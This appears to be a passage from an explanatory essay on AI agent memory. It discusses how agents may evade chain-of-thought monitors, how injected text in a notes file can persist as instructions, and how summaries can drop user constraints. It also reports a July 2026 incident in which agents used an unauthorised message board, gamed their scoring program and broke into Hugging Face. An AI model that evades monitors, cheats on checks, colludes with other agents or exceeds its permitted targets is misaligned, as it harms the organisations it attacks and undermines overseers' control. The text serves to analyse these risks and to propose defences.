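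Competition may also favour memory that is harder to read. Herd warned that progress might move the core of the processing away from natural language. A model can store lists of numbers, which may hold more information than text of the same length. Training that rewards only results does nothing to keep a model's notes clear to people. In the ARC-AGI-3 comparison, only the higher-scoring harness retained hidden reasoning, which customers can't inspect, though the developer may be able to.

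If developers train a model to avoid text that a monitor flags, the model may learn to write harmless-looking text without changing its behaviour. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents. OpenAI acknowledged in its September 2026 *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions.

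The EU's code recognizes that a model's chain of thought can become less readable, and gives this as an example of what developers should report to the Commission's AI Office. It also commits developers to giving some outside testers access to chains of thought where these exist.

### Instructions that persist

Schuurmans's dictionary stores the machine's data and instructions together. If the model's answer contained an assignment to the name `C`, the program would overwrite the prompt for state C, and the machine would follow the new text every time it entered that state. The 29 tested answers never do this, but most agents have no comparable guarantee that the model's output won't overwrite their instructions.

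For a language model, the difference between instructions and data is only a convention. Millidge points out that the model receives a single text, which may contain both a command and the documents to apply it to. System prompts mark some of this text as having more authority, and training can teach a model to respect that. But the marking is also part of the input, and the model may ignore or misunderstand it.

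A notes file makes such a misunderstanding last. Suppose the repair agent reads a customer's document containing the sentence "the refund tests are out of date and can be skipped". If the agent copies this into its notes, every later step may treat it as an established fact, because the document will have left the context window by then and the line will look like the agent's own conclusion. The result is much the same whether the original sentence was a trick or an honest mistake.

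Even rare mistakes accumulate in a permanent memory. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding a bad line to its notes at each step, and never checks or removes old lines, there is a 63% chance that the notes contain at least one bad line after 1,000 steps. An agent without lasting memory might make the same mistakes, but each would affect only a short stretch of work.

Summaries can also make an agent unsafe by leaving out information. A user may say at the start that the agent must never delete backups, and a later summary may omit this because backups haven't come up for hours. The agent may then delete one even though its memory contains no harmful instruction. A summary may also keep a statement but drop its source, so that a guess by the model looks the same as an order from the user.

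Developers can reduce these risks with ordinary software. The harness can record where each entry came from, keep the user's instructions in a file the agent can't change, and delete other entries after a set time. These measures work best when they don't rely on the model's judgement. The model still has to interpret a label such as "do not treat this as an instruction", whereas a program without access to the backups can't delete them, whatever the notes contain.

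A false belief is also much easier to remove from external memory than from a trained model's weights. Once someone finds the bad line about refund tests, they can delete it, restore an earlier copy of the notes and repeat the affected steps. But deleting the line doesn't undo a payment the agent has already made, or remove copies that other agents have stored.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's August account, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and focused on July 7 to July 13.

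About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to use a shared message board that nobody had authorised. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack, according to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a summary from an Argentine university. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat on their tasks, and that they then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept it.

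The board served as an external memory, because what one agent wrote there could become input for the others. OpenAI had not intended it as a memory, so a description of the official harness would have left it out. When classifying an agent by what persists between model calls, we therefore have to include every place where it can write and where it or another agent can later read.

A shared memory also lets agents build on each other's discoveries. With the board, one agent could find part of the cheat and others could continue from there, whereas truly isolated agents would each have had to find all of it themselves. The same arrangement would be useful for research or for repairing software.

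We can't tell from the incident how much the message board contributed to the attack, because nobody has reported a comparison in which the same agents had the same tasks and computing resources but no way to share text. We also can't use it to judge the effects of Turing-completeness, because agents on hacking tasks normally have tools for running programs, which make the whole system Turing-complete with or without the board.

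Access to shared messages didn't determine what every agent did. The version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong describes an agent that judged another agent's activity to be malicious and refused to take part. About 500 agents did not join the attack, though some may never have had the opportunity.

The messages were readable, but a person who spent one minute on each message or file would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read them all. Stored text lets people investigate an attack afterwards. To stop one in progress, someone has to know that the store exists and monitor it quickly enough, probably with the help of other models.

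The investigators also depended on OpenAI for access. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what its account discloses. A reader on LessWrong still criticised the terms as extremely restrictive and called for the kind of independence that transport accident investigators have.

OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, which checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra in none. If the two models had comparable harnesses, the difference came from the models rather than from their memory. But this is the developer's own test and covers only one kind of situation, so the result doesn't guarantee that Astra would stay within its limits in a long project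 with a shared memory.
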